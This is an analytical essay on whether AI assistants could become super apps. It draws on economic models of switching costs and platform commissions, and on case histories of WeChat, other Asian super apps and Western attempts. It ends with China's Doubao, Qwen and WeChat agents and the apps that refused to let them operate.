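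Apple could gain by keeping rival assistants small, especially one that might make people care less about which phone they own. According to an old argument from the Chicago school of economics, Apple would not profit from this, because a good assistant makes an iPhone more useful and lets Apple charge more for the phone, whoever makes the assistant. But Eisenmann and colleagues cite work by the economist Michael Whinston showing that this argument holds only if suppliers of the second product (here, the assistant) compete perfectly, the product has no economies of scale, and people cannot use it without the first. At least the last two conditions do not hold for assistants, because they are expensive to develop and people also use ChatGPT on Android phones and computers.

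Complete displacement seems to be rare, however. In the 2010 revision of their paper, Eisenmann and colleagues sorted 42 attacks by outcome. In four, the attacker largely or fully displaced the target. In thirty, it gained a place in the market while the target kept its position. The other eight failed or were going badly, and five of those were Google's, including its attempts against Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Google had an enormous number of users, but they did not bring their friends or videos to its competing services.

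The cases were chosen to develop a theory, so the proportions are not reliable estimates of the odds. Some of the thirty targets also lost later, as Microsoft's Internet Explorer did to Chrome. But even among cases chosen because a company used this strategy, the usual result was two companies sharing a market.

### What keeps a user from leaving

A switching cost is the money, effort, data or familiar habits that someone may lose by moving to another product. If two products have the same price, a user switches only if the total gain in quality over time is larger than the switching cost. Suppose a rival assistant's answers are worth $2 a month more to someone, and setting it up would be $30 worth of trouble. Switching is worthwhile only if they expect the rival to stay ahead for more than 15 months.

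This complicates Evans's argument that models of similar ability give OpenAI no protection. If the lead changes every few weeks, ChatGPT's users neither lose nor gain much by leaving, so a fairly small switching cost is enough to keep them. The same is true of people who use Siri or Google Search.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes network effects from switching costs, which arise because a person's purchases from one company fit together. For assistants, it also helps to separate habit from stored data, because using several products side by side affects the two differently.

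Users can keep a habit without effort, but changing it takes some attention. Multi-homing weakens habit, since a person can try Gemini for one trip and keep using ChatGPT for everything else. But they have to remember the alternative, so whichever product is easiest to open keeps an advantage.

Stored data, including an assistant's memory, becomes more valuable the longer someone uses the product. A person who uses two assistants splits their history between them, so each stores less of it and is easier to leave. If people could take their history with them, it would mostly stop deterring them from switching.

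Network effects differ because a person who switches alone loses the network. Suppose a messaging app is worth 10 to someone who can reach all their friends on it, and proportionally less if they can reach only some. A new app has better features, worth 3 regardless of how many friends use it. If all the friends moved together, each would gain 3. A person who moves alone loses 10 and gains 3, so nobody goes first. If a share x of the friends has already moved, the new app is worth 10x + 3 and the old one 10(1 − x), so moving is worthwhile only when x is above 35%.

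Multi-homing removes this trap, because people can install the new app and keep the old one for friends who have not moved. The new app can then grow gradually. But people still need the old app as long as some of their friends remain on it, so Meta could lose some of the time people spend on WhatsApp without losing many users.

Evans argues that an assistant's memory creates no network effect. That would matter less if each business connected to only one assistant, because a user who switched assistants would lose access to the businesses connected to the old one.

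Companies know that customers will be hard to move later, so they compete for them early with low prices and charge more once they are locked in. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. If a company expects to make an extra $30 from each customer who can't easily leave, it can afford to lose up to $30 to win one. In the simplest models, the early bargain makes up for the later high price. Farrell and Klemperer think customers usually do worse than that, and that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. Free assistants fit the bargain stage, but companies also give products away when they plan to make money from advertising, so this is weak evidence of what they will charge later.

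Switching costs also make some kinds of entry easier. A company that must charge old and new customers the same price will be tempted to keep it high to profit from old customers who are reluctant to switch, which leaves new customers to smaller rivals. ChatGPT's early growth was mostly of this easier kind, since people could start using it without giving up anything. Taking existing customers from an established company is much harder, and an assistant would have to do that to persuade households to start their grocery orders somewhere other than Amazon.

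Farrell and Klemperer also discuss "shopping costs", the bother of dealing with several suppliers at once. These costs favor a seller with a full range, such as Amazon, and make it hard for a shop with one kind of product to enter the market. They are also a reason to have a super app. An agent that can order from five shops as easily as from one would lower shopping costs for everybody, which would help small shops and reduce Amazon's advantage, though Amazon would still have its fast delivery.

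A business that could sell through the assistant has to decide whether to join it or reach customers itself. Inceoglu and Liu (2026) modeled a similar choice in *Bundling and downstream entry*, where a producer can sell through a platform that offers everything as one bundle or enter the market on its own. When consumers can use both, selling alone brings more competition but also more freedom over prices. Selling alone becomes relatively more attractive when the products are closer substitutes, or when people who like one product are less likely to like the other. The model applies more directly to something like a news or video service inside ChatGPT than to travel sites and shops, which don't sell into a single flat-price bundle.

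### What a shopping agent does to a platform's income

Guo and colleagues model a platform such as Amazon and include an AI agent that chooses for the buyer, which the earlier models lack. Three sellers offer products of high, middle and low quality. The platform lists two of them and takes a commission on their sales. Without AI, shoppers see only the two listed products. AI also gives them access to the third, and the platform earns nothing when they buy it.

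In the model, shoppers differ in how much they will pay for quality. When they compare two products themselves, they give too much weight to whatever stands out, which is always the price in the model's outcomes. They therefore undervalue quality, counting it at between half and all of its true worth. An AI assistant picks the two best products for each shopper, who then makes the same mistake in comparing them. An agent avoids the mistake by choosing for the shopper. Sellers know which system is in use and set their prices accordingly.

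An agent can push prices down or up. It adds a competitor, which lowers prices, but it also recognizes the full value of a better product, which lets the seller of the best product charge more. The paper's formulas show that either effect can be larger. Suppose the platform lists products of quality 2.5 and 0.5, shoppers' willingness to pay for a unit of quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and shoppers without AI count quality at 70% of its worth. Without AI, the better product costs 1.47, and the platform earns its commission on sales worth 0.81 per potential customer.

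If the outside product has a quality of 1.1, the agent hardly threatens the best product, whose price rises to 1.52. The platform can replace its weakest product with the outside one and earn commission on sales of 0.90. If the outside product has a quality of 2.1, the two good products compete so hard that the price of the best one falls to 0.50. The platform then earns commission on sales of only 0.38, even if it lists the outside product. Shoppers gain about 6% in the first case and 70% in the second.

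Guo and colleagues say their results for a fixed choice of listed products also apply if another company supplies the AI. In this example, if the platform kept its original two products and ChatGPT became the agent, its commissionable sales would rise from 0.81 to 0.84 in the first case and fall to 0.32 in the second. So a platform can lose most of its commission income even if the quality of its products doesn't fall. How much it loses depends on whether good alternatives exist elsewhere. Amazon faces less risk on products that few others sell than on ordinary branded goods available in fifty shops.

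If the platform lists the high-quality and low-quality products, the assistant that only recommends lowers both prices, and shoppers as a group gain at the platform's expense. But some shoppers who used to buy the best product end up worse off, even though it is still on their short list and now costs less. The list also contains the middle product, which makes the best one look expensive for what it adds. These shoppers choose the middle product and lose more in quality than they save. An assistant can therefore rank products correctly and still lead people to a worse choice by showing them an alternative.

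If the platform instead lists the high-quality and middle products, the assistant can cause prices to rise. The middle seller appears on some short lists beside the best product and on others beside the cheapest, but it can set only one price. Cutting that price to win over people who see the cheapest product would reduce what it earns from everyone else, so it sometimes gives up on those people and charges more. The seller of the best product then faces less price competition and raises its price too.

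In this model, a platform that can choose will generally prefer an agent to an assistant that recommends products, and will list the two better products. It may still earn less with an agent than it did before AI, which matters if competition forces it to offer one anyway.

Guo and colleagues count only commissions and leave out advertising, which is a serious omission for Amazon. With advertising included, Amazon might well prefer a short list on which it can sell places. The model also assumes that the AI knows every shopper's preferences perfectly and never favors whoever pays. It has only three products, which cost nothing to make, and the sellers can't refuse to take part. The model shows that an honest agent can help or hurt a platform, but not how large the effect would be in a real market.

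Commissions complicate an assistant provider's incentives. Guo and colleagues describe another 2026 model, by Kumar, Manshadi and Tumu, in which a platform decides how many questions to ask before making a recommendation. A platform paid by commission may want to ask more questions, because knowing people's tastes better lets prices rise. The higher prices can cancel out what consumers gain from a better match.

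### Whether agents turn platforms into suppliers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that platforms such as search engines, marketplaces and social networks have power because they decide what people see. In their account, a platform's ranking would no longer matter much if each person had an agent that gathered offers from many platforms and ranked them by that person's own preferences. The platform would go "from curator to commodity pipe", supplying goods or information to an agent that does the choosing.

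One argument starts from the falling cost of work that machines can do and people can measure. This includes comparing prices, moving records and keeping several accounts up to date. The trouble of doing these tasks is much of the reason people and businesses stay with their current providers. An agent could list a holiday apartment on five sites and keep all five calendars in step. The owner would then depend less on any one site, although the agent can't increase the supply of apartments.

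Some of the incumbents' advantages would survive. A marketplace that has settled millions of disputes can recognize fraud more quickly and cheaply than a new one. Catalini and colleagues expect this ability to become more valuable, because agents can also flood a market with fake listings and reviews. They suggest measuring a marketplace by its verified activity alone. A site with 10 million listings that can verify 20% of them would have a useful size of 2 million, and a rival couldn't catch up just by generating more listings. They also think that shared norms and status are hard to copy, and that an agent can copy a person's list of contacts but can't make those contacts move to another network. By this reasoning, Amazon's record of reliable sellers and Meta's networks are safer than Google's or Amazon's power to rank results.

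Catalini and colleagues expect platforms to resist agents by restricting access and requiring proof that a human is present. They think blocking agents will be difficult because an agent can scroll and click like a person. They may underestimate how much control Apple and Google have over agents on phones.

This part of the paper is a strategic argument that uses the terms of its economic model, not a formal result of that model. It does not work out prices for agents and platforms or say how many agents would compete. The conclusion also depends on whose interests the agent serves. Catalini and colleagues say that whoever controls the last screen a person sees will control the economic value. If OpenAI controls that screen, the person has exchanged one company's ranking for another's, and OpenAI may sell places in its ranking.

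Their reasoning about switching also applies to assistants. If an agent can move a company's payroll records to a new system, it can probably move a person's preferences and past orders from ChatGPT to Gemini. Only knowledge that can't be exported would still keep the user on ChatGPT. Easy switching would then hurt Google and Amazon without giving OpenAI a secure position in their place, which is close to what Evans expects.

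Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) agree that agents could take control of recommendations away from the platforms but doubt that this will happen by itself. Their essay, *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, has no formal model. They imagine shoppers' agents negotiating directly with sellers' agents, so that sellers compete less on visibility and more on value. This would require machine-readable data, clear rules about who is liable for mistakes, and companies willing to rebuild their business around it. The large platforms can afford the investment but have little reason to undermine their own income, and the newcomers who do have a reason to invest lack the money. Unless somebody deliberately builds a more open alternative, they expect each large company to put an agent inside its own closed system, making it harder for users to leave.

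## WeChat, its imitators and the attempts outside Asia

WeChat is the best-known closed system of this kind, and Tencent took six years to assemble it. Each part relied on something the previous one had provided, such as users, a wallet or businesses that already dealt with customers in the app.

### How Tencent built WeChat

Tencent already had a huge number of users on QQ, a desktop messenger, when one of its teams began working on a phone messenger in October 2010. WeChat came out in January 2011. Growth was slow until May, when the team added voice messages that users recorded by holding down a button. By 2012 WeChat had 100 million users, who opened it often because their friends were writing to them.

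Tencent then let businesses and public bodies open official accounts, which could send messages to followers and offer simple services such as hospital registration. There were 8 million of these accounts by the end of 2014, which meant many organizations were already on WeChat before mini programs existed.

Tencent added payments to WeChat in 2013. But Alipay, the payment service of the e-commerce company Alibaba, already dominated online payment in China, and its users had no obvious need for another wallet.

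Chinese families give money in red envelopes at Lunar New Year, and for the 2014 holiday Tencent let people send digital ones through WeChat. A user could also put a sum into a group chat, where the first friends to respond each got a share. The money went into the recipients' WeChat wallets, and they had to link a bank card to move it to their bank. Senders were therefore using their own money to recruit customers for Tencent's payment service. People sent 16 million envelopes in 2014, 1 billion in 2015 and 8 billion in 2016. By March 2016 WeChat Pay had more than 300 million users.

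Tencent also promoted the envelopes heavily, so networks of friends don't fully explain their success. But Alibaba copied them in its own messenger, Laiwang, where few people had friends to send them to, and Laiwang never caught on. Alibaba later ran a prize game that rewarded Alipay users for adding ten friends, but Alipay still didn't become a place where people chat.

WeChat added mini programs in 2017. By then it could identify a customer, take a payment and open a program from a printed code, so a restaurant needed to add little more than its menu. Developers had made 580,000 mini programs by January 2018, and daily users rose from 160 million in 2017 to 450 million in 2021. Tencent (2024) reported that sales through mini programs exceeded 2 trillion yuan (about $280 billion) in the third quarter of 2024, with growth in food ordering, electric vehicle charging and medical services.

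Tencent's managers attributed most of that value to services rather than physical goods, NBC Washington reported. WeChat is therefore a better precedent for an assistant that orders lunch than for one that takes sales from Amazon. Tencent is still trying to win shoppers from Alibaba and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

WeChat and Weixin had 1.449 billion monthly users at the end of September 2026, according to Tencent's third-quarter results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). That was only 2% more than a year earlier. Tencent now has to grow mainly by getting existing users to do more in the app, where it is testing an AI agent that works with mini programs.

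### What Tencent earns from it

Tencent does not publish separate accounts for WeChat, but its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) gives some idea of the app's value to the company. Tencent's revenue was 752 billion yuan, including 242 billion from games, 229 billion from financial and business services, and 145 billion from advertising.

These figures set an upper limit on Tencent's take rate, the share of a sale's value that it keeps. In late 2024, mini programs were handling sales at a rate of more than 8 trillion yuan a year. Even if all of Tencent's revenue from financial and business services came from those sales, it would be keeping less than 3% of their value. The true share must be lower, because that revenue also includes cloud computing, loans and payments in ordinary shops. Adding all of Tencent's advertising revenue would still leave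 the figure below 5%. Apple usually charges 15% or 30% on digital purchases in iPhone apps, and WeChat offers little evidence that an assistant's maker could charge similar commissions on everyday services.

Mini programs also help Tencent sell advertising. When someone taps an ad and buys in a mini program, Tencent can see that the ad led to a sale, and advertisers will pay more for such ads. Tencent says their growing share was one reason its advertising prices rose in 2025. Its *Announcement of the Results* (2026) for the second quarter lists the same kind of advertising as one reason for a 22% rise in advertising revenue. OpenAI could follow this model by charging little for the sale itself and more for ads that lead to one.

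An essay by Dilemma Works argues that WeChat is closer to a browser than to a super app, because other companies build the mini programs and Tencent only gives people access to them, as Google does with websites in Chrome. This usefully corrects the idea that Tencent built hundreds of services. But Chrome opens almost any site, and the same site works in other browsers, which is not true of mini programs. An AI assistant would be more like Chrome if it operated ordinary websites, and more like WeChat if it relied on approved connectors.

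### Which conditions helped

Bank cards were already common in China when WeChat Pay arrived, contrary to a common assumption. The People's Bank of China counted 4.2 billion at the end of 2013, about three per person, and WeChat Pay depended on people linking one. But China had only about 0.3 credit cards per person and lacked convenient ways to pay. Dilemma Works notes that shoppers mostly used cash and that banks had no consumer-friendly system for paying online. WeChat Pay was a large improvement. An American whose card is already stored with Apple and Amazon has much less to gain from another wallet.

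Many Chinese people first went online with a phone. Phones overtook desktop computers as the most common way to use the internet in China in mid-2012, according to the China Internet Network Information Center, as WeChat was spreading. But Tencent's existing users knew the company from its desktop messenger. Phones are also the main way people go online in India and Brazil, where WhatsApp is very popular but has not become a super app like WeChat.

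Google Play does not operate in China. Jia, Nieborg and Poell (2022) point out in *On super apps and app stores* that Tencent became dominant without making phones or an operating system. Phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi ran competing app stores, and Tencent had its own, MyApp. No single company could therefore keep mini programs off Android phones or demand a share of the sales made through them.

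This probably made mini programs easier to introduce, but super apps can exist alongside Google Play. *Super-appification* (van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 super apps from 22 countries and took its basic data from Google Play.

Jia and colleagues put more weight on Tencent's structure and money. Tencent used its access to capital to buy stakes in other companies, and combined these holdings with the tools and distribution it offered developers. In 2014, for example, it bought 15% of the online retailer JD.com and gave JD a prominent place in WeChat. Tencent had hundreds of millions of users and still bought stakes in some of its most important partners, whereas Thompson argues that a company with enough users attracts developers without having to pay them.

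The Chinese state also helped WeChat by promoting e-commerce and blocking Facebook, an obvious competitor. But a local messenger could win without this protection, as KakaoTalk did in South Korea and LINE did in Japan, where Facebook and WhatsApp were available.

For years, Tencent and Alibaba kept their services from working together. WeChat users could not normally open links to Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, and Tencent stopped them from sharing Alipay's red envelopes. Chinese regulators told the large platforms to open up to each other in 2021, and in September 2024 Alibaba announced that Taobao would accept WeChat Pay. The blocking started after WeChat had hundreds of millions of users, so it cannot explain how the app became popular. It may have helped Tencent's partners, such as JD, but it did not stop people from using Taobao.

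WeChat became a super app in China even though most of its payment users also used Alipay. In an S&P Global survey quoted in Glenbrook's *Chinese Consumers Live on ‘Super Apps’ Thanks To In-App Payment System*, 90% of adult internet users used WeChat Pay, 94% used Alipay and 86% used both. About 96% of WeChat Pay users therefore also used Alipay.

Apple's App Store operates in China, and Apple could have forbidden mini programs on iPhones but has mostly tolerated them. In 2017, however, a dispute over Apple's commission led Tencent to suspend tipping in the iPhone version of WeChat. In November 2025 Apple offered mini program developers a reduced commission of 15% on digital purchases.

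Apple had good reason to be lenient with WeChat, which had 889 million monthly users by 2016. Few people in China would have bought a phone that couldn't run it. Apple might treat an American assistant similarly if iPhone owners cared about it as much. But they can also use the assistant in a browser, so restricting the app's features would be less likely to make them switch phones. The US government accuses Apple of suppressing super apps in America.

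### The other Asian super apps

Van der Vlist and colleagues sort super apps into four types. "Swiss-Army Knife" apps put many services into one app, "Family" apps spread through a company's subsidiaries, and "Host" and "Hub" apps rely on outside developers. The service each company started with also matters to an assistant's maker, because it determined how often people used the app and what each use cost.

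| App | Began with | Spread to | Did it make money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alipay, China | Payment for purchases on Taobao, 2004 | Bills, shops, savings, loans, mini programs | Yes, with lending earning more revenue than payment by 2020 |
| KakaoTalk, South Korea | Messaging, 2010 | Games, payment, taxis, banking | Its owner was profitable, but its payment company lost money from 2021 to 2024 |
| LINE, Japan | Messaging, 2011 | Games, music, news, payment | The older business did, but newer services pushed the company into a loss in 2019 |
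| Grab, Southeast Asia | Taxi booking, 2012 | Food delivery, payment, loans | Not for a full year until 2025 |
| Gojek, Indonesia | Motorcycle taxis and couriers by phone, 2010 | More than 20 services at its peak | No, its parent company made large losses |

Alipay began by holding a buyer's money until the goods arrived, so that strangers could trust each other enough to trade on Taobao. It became as widespread as WeChat Pay without having a network of friends to build on. Payments also gave its owner, Ant Group, the customers and data to build a lending business. Ant reported that lending brought in 39% of its revenue in the first half of 2020, compared with 36% from payments. Chinese regulators stopped Ant's planned share sale that November and later made it restructure its lending, which left its most lucrative business the most exposed to state intervention.

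KakaoTalk made its first annual profit in 2012, after it began distributing games. Its owner, Kakao, put taxis and banking into separate apps that share its brand and accounts, which is closer to a Family than to one app for everything. Although almost everyone in South Korea uses KakaoTalk, Kakao's payment business did not become profitable quickly.

LINE's experience in Japan is evidence against the idea that messaging leads naturally to payment. Most people in Japan used LINE, and shoppers there relied heavily on cash, much as Chinese shoppers had. LINE launched its payment service in 2014, but these advantages were not enough against PayPay, which entered the market in 2018 and attracted customers with very large cash rebates. LINE spent heavily to compete, later came under common ownership with PayPay, and closed its payment service in Japan in 2025.

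Grab and Gojek started with transport, where every trip requires a driver. They subsidized rides and meals to win customers, and Grab lost $3.6 billion in 2021, although much of that was accounting charges. Gojek closed its massage and cleaning services in 2020. GoTo, Gojek's parent company, agreed in 2023 to give TikTok control of its online marketplace, Tokopedia.

The difference between the messengers and the transport companies fits Bakos and Brynjolfsson's finding that bundles work best when each use costs little. Kakao can carry another message for almost nothing, but Grab can't deliver another dinner that cheaply. An agent falls in between, because each errand has an inference cost but usually doesn't require the assistant's maker to employ another worker. If the errand is ordering dinner, the customer pays the restaurant and the courier.

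### Attempts in America and Europe

Facebook's Messenger had the kind of user network that WeChat had started with. About 900 million people used it each month when Facebook opened it in April 2016 to bots, automated accounts that businesses could use to chat with customers. A customer could, for example, order flowers by messaging a florist's bot. Americans could already send money to friends in Messenger. Developers made more than 100,000 bots within about a year.

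But the bots understood little of what people typed. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, acknowledged the same year that the bots had been overhyped, and in 2017 Facebook let developers replace typing with menus. That change is good evidence that the bots' poor grasp of language was the problem. With menus, though, a bot offered customers much the same thing as the florist's website, and most American businesses already had a website. By Thompson's argument, the bots should have done better, because Facebook had both the users and the developers.

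Facebook also tested an assistant called M, which it introduced to a small group of people in California in August 2015. They could ask for almost anything in Messenger, such as a restaurant booking or a call to cancel a cable subscription. Software handled the requests it could, and Facebook's staff did the rest through websites and phone calls. Facebook closed M in January 2018. Wired reported, citing one person familiar with the project, that software had never handled more than about 30% of the work. Facebook never tried to offer such a service to hundreds of millions of people, and it could hardly have hired enough staff to do so.

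Facebook introduced WhatsApp payments in Brazil in June 2020, and the central bank suspended them about a week later. When WhatsApp resumed payments between friends in 2021, the central bank had already launched Pix, an instant payment system that worked through the apps of Brazil's banks and was free for individuals. People's friends were already on WhatsApp, but Pix had largely removed the need for a new wallet to pay them.

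Amazon could sell things through its voice assistant, Alexa, without another company's permission, and it already had the shop, the warehouses and its customers' cards and addresses. Outside developers had made more than 100,000 "skills", or voice apps, for Alexa by 2019. But The Information reported in August 2018 that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about 90% of those who tried it did not try it again. Amazon disputed the 2% figure. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing internal Amazon documents, that people mostly used Alexa to play music, set timers and control lights.

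The low share of Alexa users who bought anything by voice could just mean that the others didn't know they could. The small number of repeat purchases is stronger evidence against voice shopping, because those customers knew how to do it and chose not to continue. Products are hard to compare from a spoken list, and Alexa's skills were hard to discover without a screen. ChatGPT can show pictures and prices, so Alexa's record is better evidence about voice shopping than about assistants in general.

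Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in 2019 that he wanted the company to be an "operating system for your everyday life". Like Grab, Uber began with ride-hailing and expanded into food delivery, and in 2022 it added trains and coaches in Britain. In 2024 its transport and delivery businesses accounted for 97% of its $163 billion in bookings, and it made an operating profit of $2.8 billion. Uber did not become a super app, but it built a good business from two services that share customers and drivers. It probably went no further because people already had good apps for hotels, banking and most other things, although Uber's accounts alone can't prove this. Grab went further mainly in finance, where many of its customers had fewer alternatives.

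PayPal released what it called a super app in September 2021, combining payment with savings, bills, shopping deals and messages. The average active PayPal account made about 45 payments that year, fewer than one a week, so most customers had little reason to open the app daily. In February 2022 PayPal dropped its target of 750 million accounts and said it would focus on people who used it more. It also disclosed that 4.5 million accounts were illegitimate, created to collect rewards for joining. Unlike WeChat's red envelopes, which had recruited people whose friends already used the service, PayPal's rewards had paid strangers to sign up.

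Elon Musk said in October 2022 that buying Twitter would speed up the creation of X, "the everything app". A year later he told employees that he expected X to handle people's entire financial lives by the end of 2024. X had not opened a payment service to the public by then, and in January 2025 it announced a partnership with Visa for a digital wallet. Some of the delay came from having to obtain money transfer licenses state by state. X also started from a weaker position than WeChat, because its users mostly read posts by strangers and have little reason to send them money. By Musk's account, X had lost about half of its advertising revenue by July 2023, which left it less to spend on attracting wallet customers.

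### What the cases can show about assistants

These apps are well known because they succeeded, made big promises or failed conspicuously, so we can't use them to estimate how often such attempts work. Van der Vlist and colleagues left out apps that mainly promised to combine services but had not done so. That makes sense for describing super apps, but it excludes many of the failures. They also counted 12,719 apps from the companies behind their 41 super apps, of which 8,442 had since disappeared from the app stores. Some of these may have been games or old versions, but companies with successful super apps evidently drop many other products.

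It is also hard to separate the effects of the conditions that helped WeChat, because Tencent had all of them at once. The other cases offer a little evidence. Alipay became just as common without a network of friends. Messenger had such a network but did not become a super app in a country where people could already pay easily. The need for a better way to pay therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as a network of friends, though LINE's defeat shows that a rival can meet that need instead.

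WeChat's network of users brought people back every day, spread the wallet from one user to the next and made the app hard to leave. An assistant has no such network. It may get frequent visits because, unlike PayPal, it is useful for many things, but one person's use of ChatGPT does little to bring in their friends.

People who expect assistants to succeed can argue that an assistant doesn't need a network like WeChat's. Tencent used that network to build a payment system and attract businesses, but Americans already have cards, and their shops and airlines already have websites. If an agent can operate those websites, it can start running errands without every business having to join.

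Among the older cases, M is the best evidence for this reply. Its staff could deal with almost any business, even one that had never heard of M, but M had no cheap replacement for them. If a model can now do the same work reliably for a few cents, M's main obstacle is gone. Businesses could still block the agent, though they had little reason to block M when its requests came from a person on the phone.

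## Chinese assistants against Chinese super apps

The owners of China's largest apps have already had to decide whether to let AI agents use them. In December 2025 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and Douyin, introduced a phone assistant that could operate other companies' apps. A month later Alibaba connected its assistant, Qwen, to its shopping, payment and travel services. Tencent began testing an agent inside WeChat in June 2026. People in China already had super apps when these assistants arrived, so the country is the closest existing test of whether an assistant can displace one.

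### The Doubao phone

Most people use Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose assistant, as an ordinary app, like ChatGPT. Such an app has little power over the other apps on a phone, so ByteDance worked on its phone assistant with Nubia, a phone brand that built a prototype handset called the M153.

Android normally lets only system software simulate touches in other apps, but a phone's maker can grant that permission, and Nubia did. Once the user agreed, the assistant read the screen, worked out the next step, tapped or typed as a person would, and then read the screen again. Although nobody had asked the shops for their consent, it could search for a product in several shopping apps and put the cheapest offer in the basket.

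Within days, owners of the M153 reported that WeChat closed unexpectedly when the assistant ran it. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* quoted a WeChat representative as saying that the company had taken no specific action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls. ByteDance then withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. It soon restricted the assistant's use in banking and payment apps, in some games, and for collecting the rewards apps give active users.

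ByteDance released a consumer version of Doubao Phone Assistant on September 14, 2026. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a car to the office, and the assistant confirms the address, picks a type of vehicle and starts the order. But ByteDance now lets the assistant operate other apps only as a beta feature. According to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026), the assistant can also answer questions about what is on the screen and search the phone's photos, messages and notes.

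With the new version, developers can tell ByteDance whether the assistant may operate their app, and can set different rules for particular pages and actions. After a 30-day consultation, ByteDance planned to expand the assistant gradually to other companies' apps, except those whose developers had refused. The assistant may therefore operate an app whose developer hasn't responded, though the developer can still refuse later.

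By mid-October, 151 apps had refused. Yicai Global counted 65 from Tencent's group of companies, including WeChat, and 23 from Alibaba's. Another 14 belonged to the video company Kuaishou and 11 to Meituan, which is best known for food delivery. The other 38 included apps from large banks and the three biggest telecom operators. Several AI assistants also refused, including DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao.

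That is a tiny share of all Chinese apps, but it covers many of the errands people would give an agent. Without access to WeChat, Alipay, Taobao and Meituan, the assistant can't message most of a user's friends, pay in the usual way or order from two of the country's main shopping and delivery companies. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, concludes that models can now operate a phone and that the remaining obstacle is permission from the apps, which most still don't give.

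ByteDance's list does not give the apps' reasons for refusing. Rivalry probably explains some of the refusals, since DeepSeek and Kimi compete directly with Doubao. It is a less likely reason for a bank, which has to worry about fraud and about who is liable when software makes a transfer. Tencent could have either reason. But *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) reported that Tencent had agreed in June to let WeChat take commands from the assistants of Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, so it doesn't object to every outside assistant. Tencent can decide which commands WeChat accepts, whereas an assistant that taps the screen can do almost anything the user could.

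An app could also refuse to run on the phone at all. On September 24, owners of the NaviX Ultra, the Nubia phone sold with the new assistant, reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had shown them a warning about their device and logged them out. ByteDance said its assistant had not operated any of Tencent's games, and nobody has confirmed the cause. Few buyers would want the phone if they believed the assistant could get them locked out of a popular game or WeChat.

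ByteDance may be looking for a way around phone makers too. It is reportedly testing a separate personal assistant app linked to Doubao, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026). Such an app could reach far more people than two Nubia phones. But without special permission from each phone's maker, it would probably depend more on connectors, and therefore on the consent of the same app companies.

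### Qwen and Alibaba's own services

Alibaba owns Taobao and is closely tied to Alipay's operator, Ant Group, so it did not have to persuade either one to work with Qwen. DoNews' *月活从306万到1.58亿*, an opinion column from November 2026, reports that Qwen's predecessor, Tongyi, had only 3 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025. Alibaba relaunched the app as Qwen in November 2025, and it had passed 100 million monthly users by January 15, 2026.

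On the same day, Alibaba connected Qwen to Taobao, Alipay, its fast-delivery service, the travel site Fliggy and the map app Amap. Users could now ask Qwen to carry out more than 400 kinds of task, which is close to what a super app does. If someone asks for 40 cups of tea from a particular chain, Qwen orders them through the delivery service and takes payment through Alipay, all within the chat.

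Alibaba then spent 3 billion yuan (about $420 million) on a Lunar New Year promotion. On February 6, the first day, people placed more than 10 million orders through Qwen, and its daily users rose by 51 million. Qwen overtook Doubao at the top of Apple's App Store chart.

The promotion showed that Qwen could handle orders on a very large scale. It is weak evidence that people prefer to shop through an assistant, because Alibaba was paying them to try it. DoNews lists keeping users after the subsidies as one of Qwen's weaknesses but gives no retention rate. It reports that Qwen had 158 million monthly users in September, so the app stayed larger than it was before the promotion. Even if the promotion caused the whole increase of about 58 million monthly users since January, Alibaba would have spent about 52 yuan ($7) on each additional user.

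But a monthly user may open Qwen only to get help with homework. A more useful measure would be how many of February's customers ordered again at full price in, say, May. Repeat purchases were also better evidence about Alexa. We would also need to know whether Qwen's orders were new to Alibaba. If someone buys tea through Qwen instead of the Taobao app, Alibaba may earn no more than before, or less because the buyer doesn't see the app's ads.

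Alibaba has since opened Qwen to other companies. In June it added KFC, Luckin Coffee and airlines (Li, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen to KFC, Luckin Coffee, and airlines*). By August it had a platform where outside companies could build agents for the Qwen app, and the first partners came from more than ten sectors (China Economic Review, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers*). The courier company SF Express, for example, built an agent that remembers a user's address and arranges a pickup when asked.

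These agents have much the same role as mini programs. A coffee chain gives up little by joining, because it earns money from the coffee however the order arrives. SF Express's decision to join is more surprising, since Alibaba's own logistics company, Cainiao, is on the same platform. SF Express evidently thought the extra orders were worth the risk that Qwen might favor Cainiao.

Alibaba also wants to put its AI on phones below the level of apps. In September it announced Qwen Intelligence, a package of AI software that phone makers can use to build agents into their devices (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*, Alibaba's news site). A phone maker that used it to operate WeChat would presumably need Tencent's permission, as ByteDance does.

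### Tencent's two assistants

Tencent first promoted a separate assistant app, Yuanbao. In November 2026 its president, Martin Lau, said Yuanbao had been less successful than Tencent had expected and that the company had substantially cut its spending on the app. TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026) reports that Tencent will now focus on improving Yuanbao's information and advice rather than on gaining users. DoNews ranks Qwen second among Chinese AI apps, behind Doubao, which implies Yuanbao had fewer than 158 million monthly users in September.

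The other assistant, Xiaowei, is part of WeChat. Tencent opened an early version to some users in late June. *騰訊微信測試 AI 助理 Agent 瞄準 14 億用戶生活應用* (何, 2026) reports that they could type or speak to it and ask it to sort through their chats, draft replies, and book a flight, call a taxi or order food through mini programs. Some transactions took several minutes, and users often had to step in.

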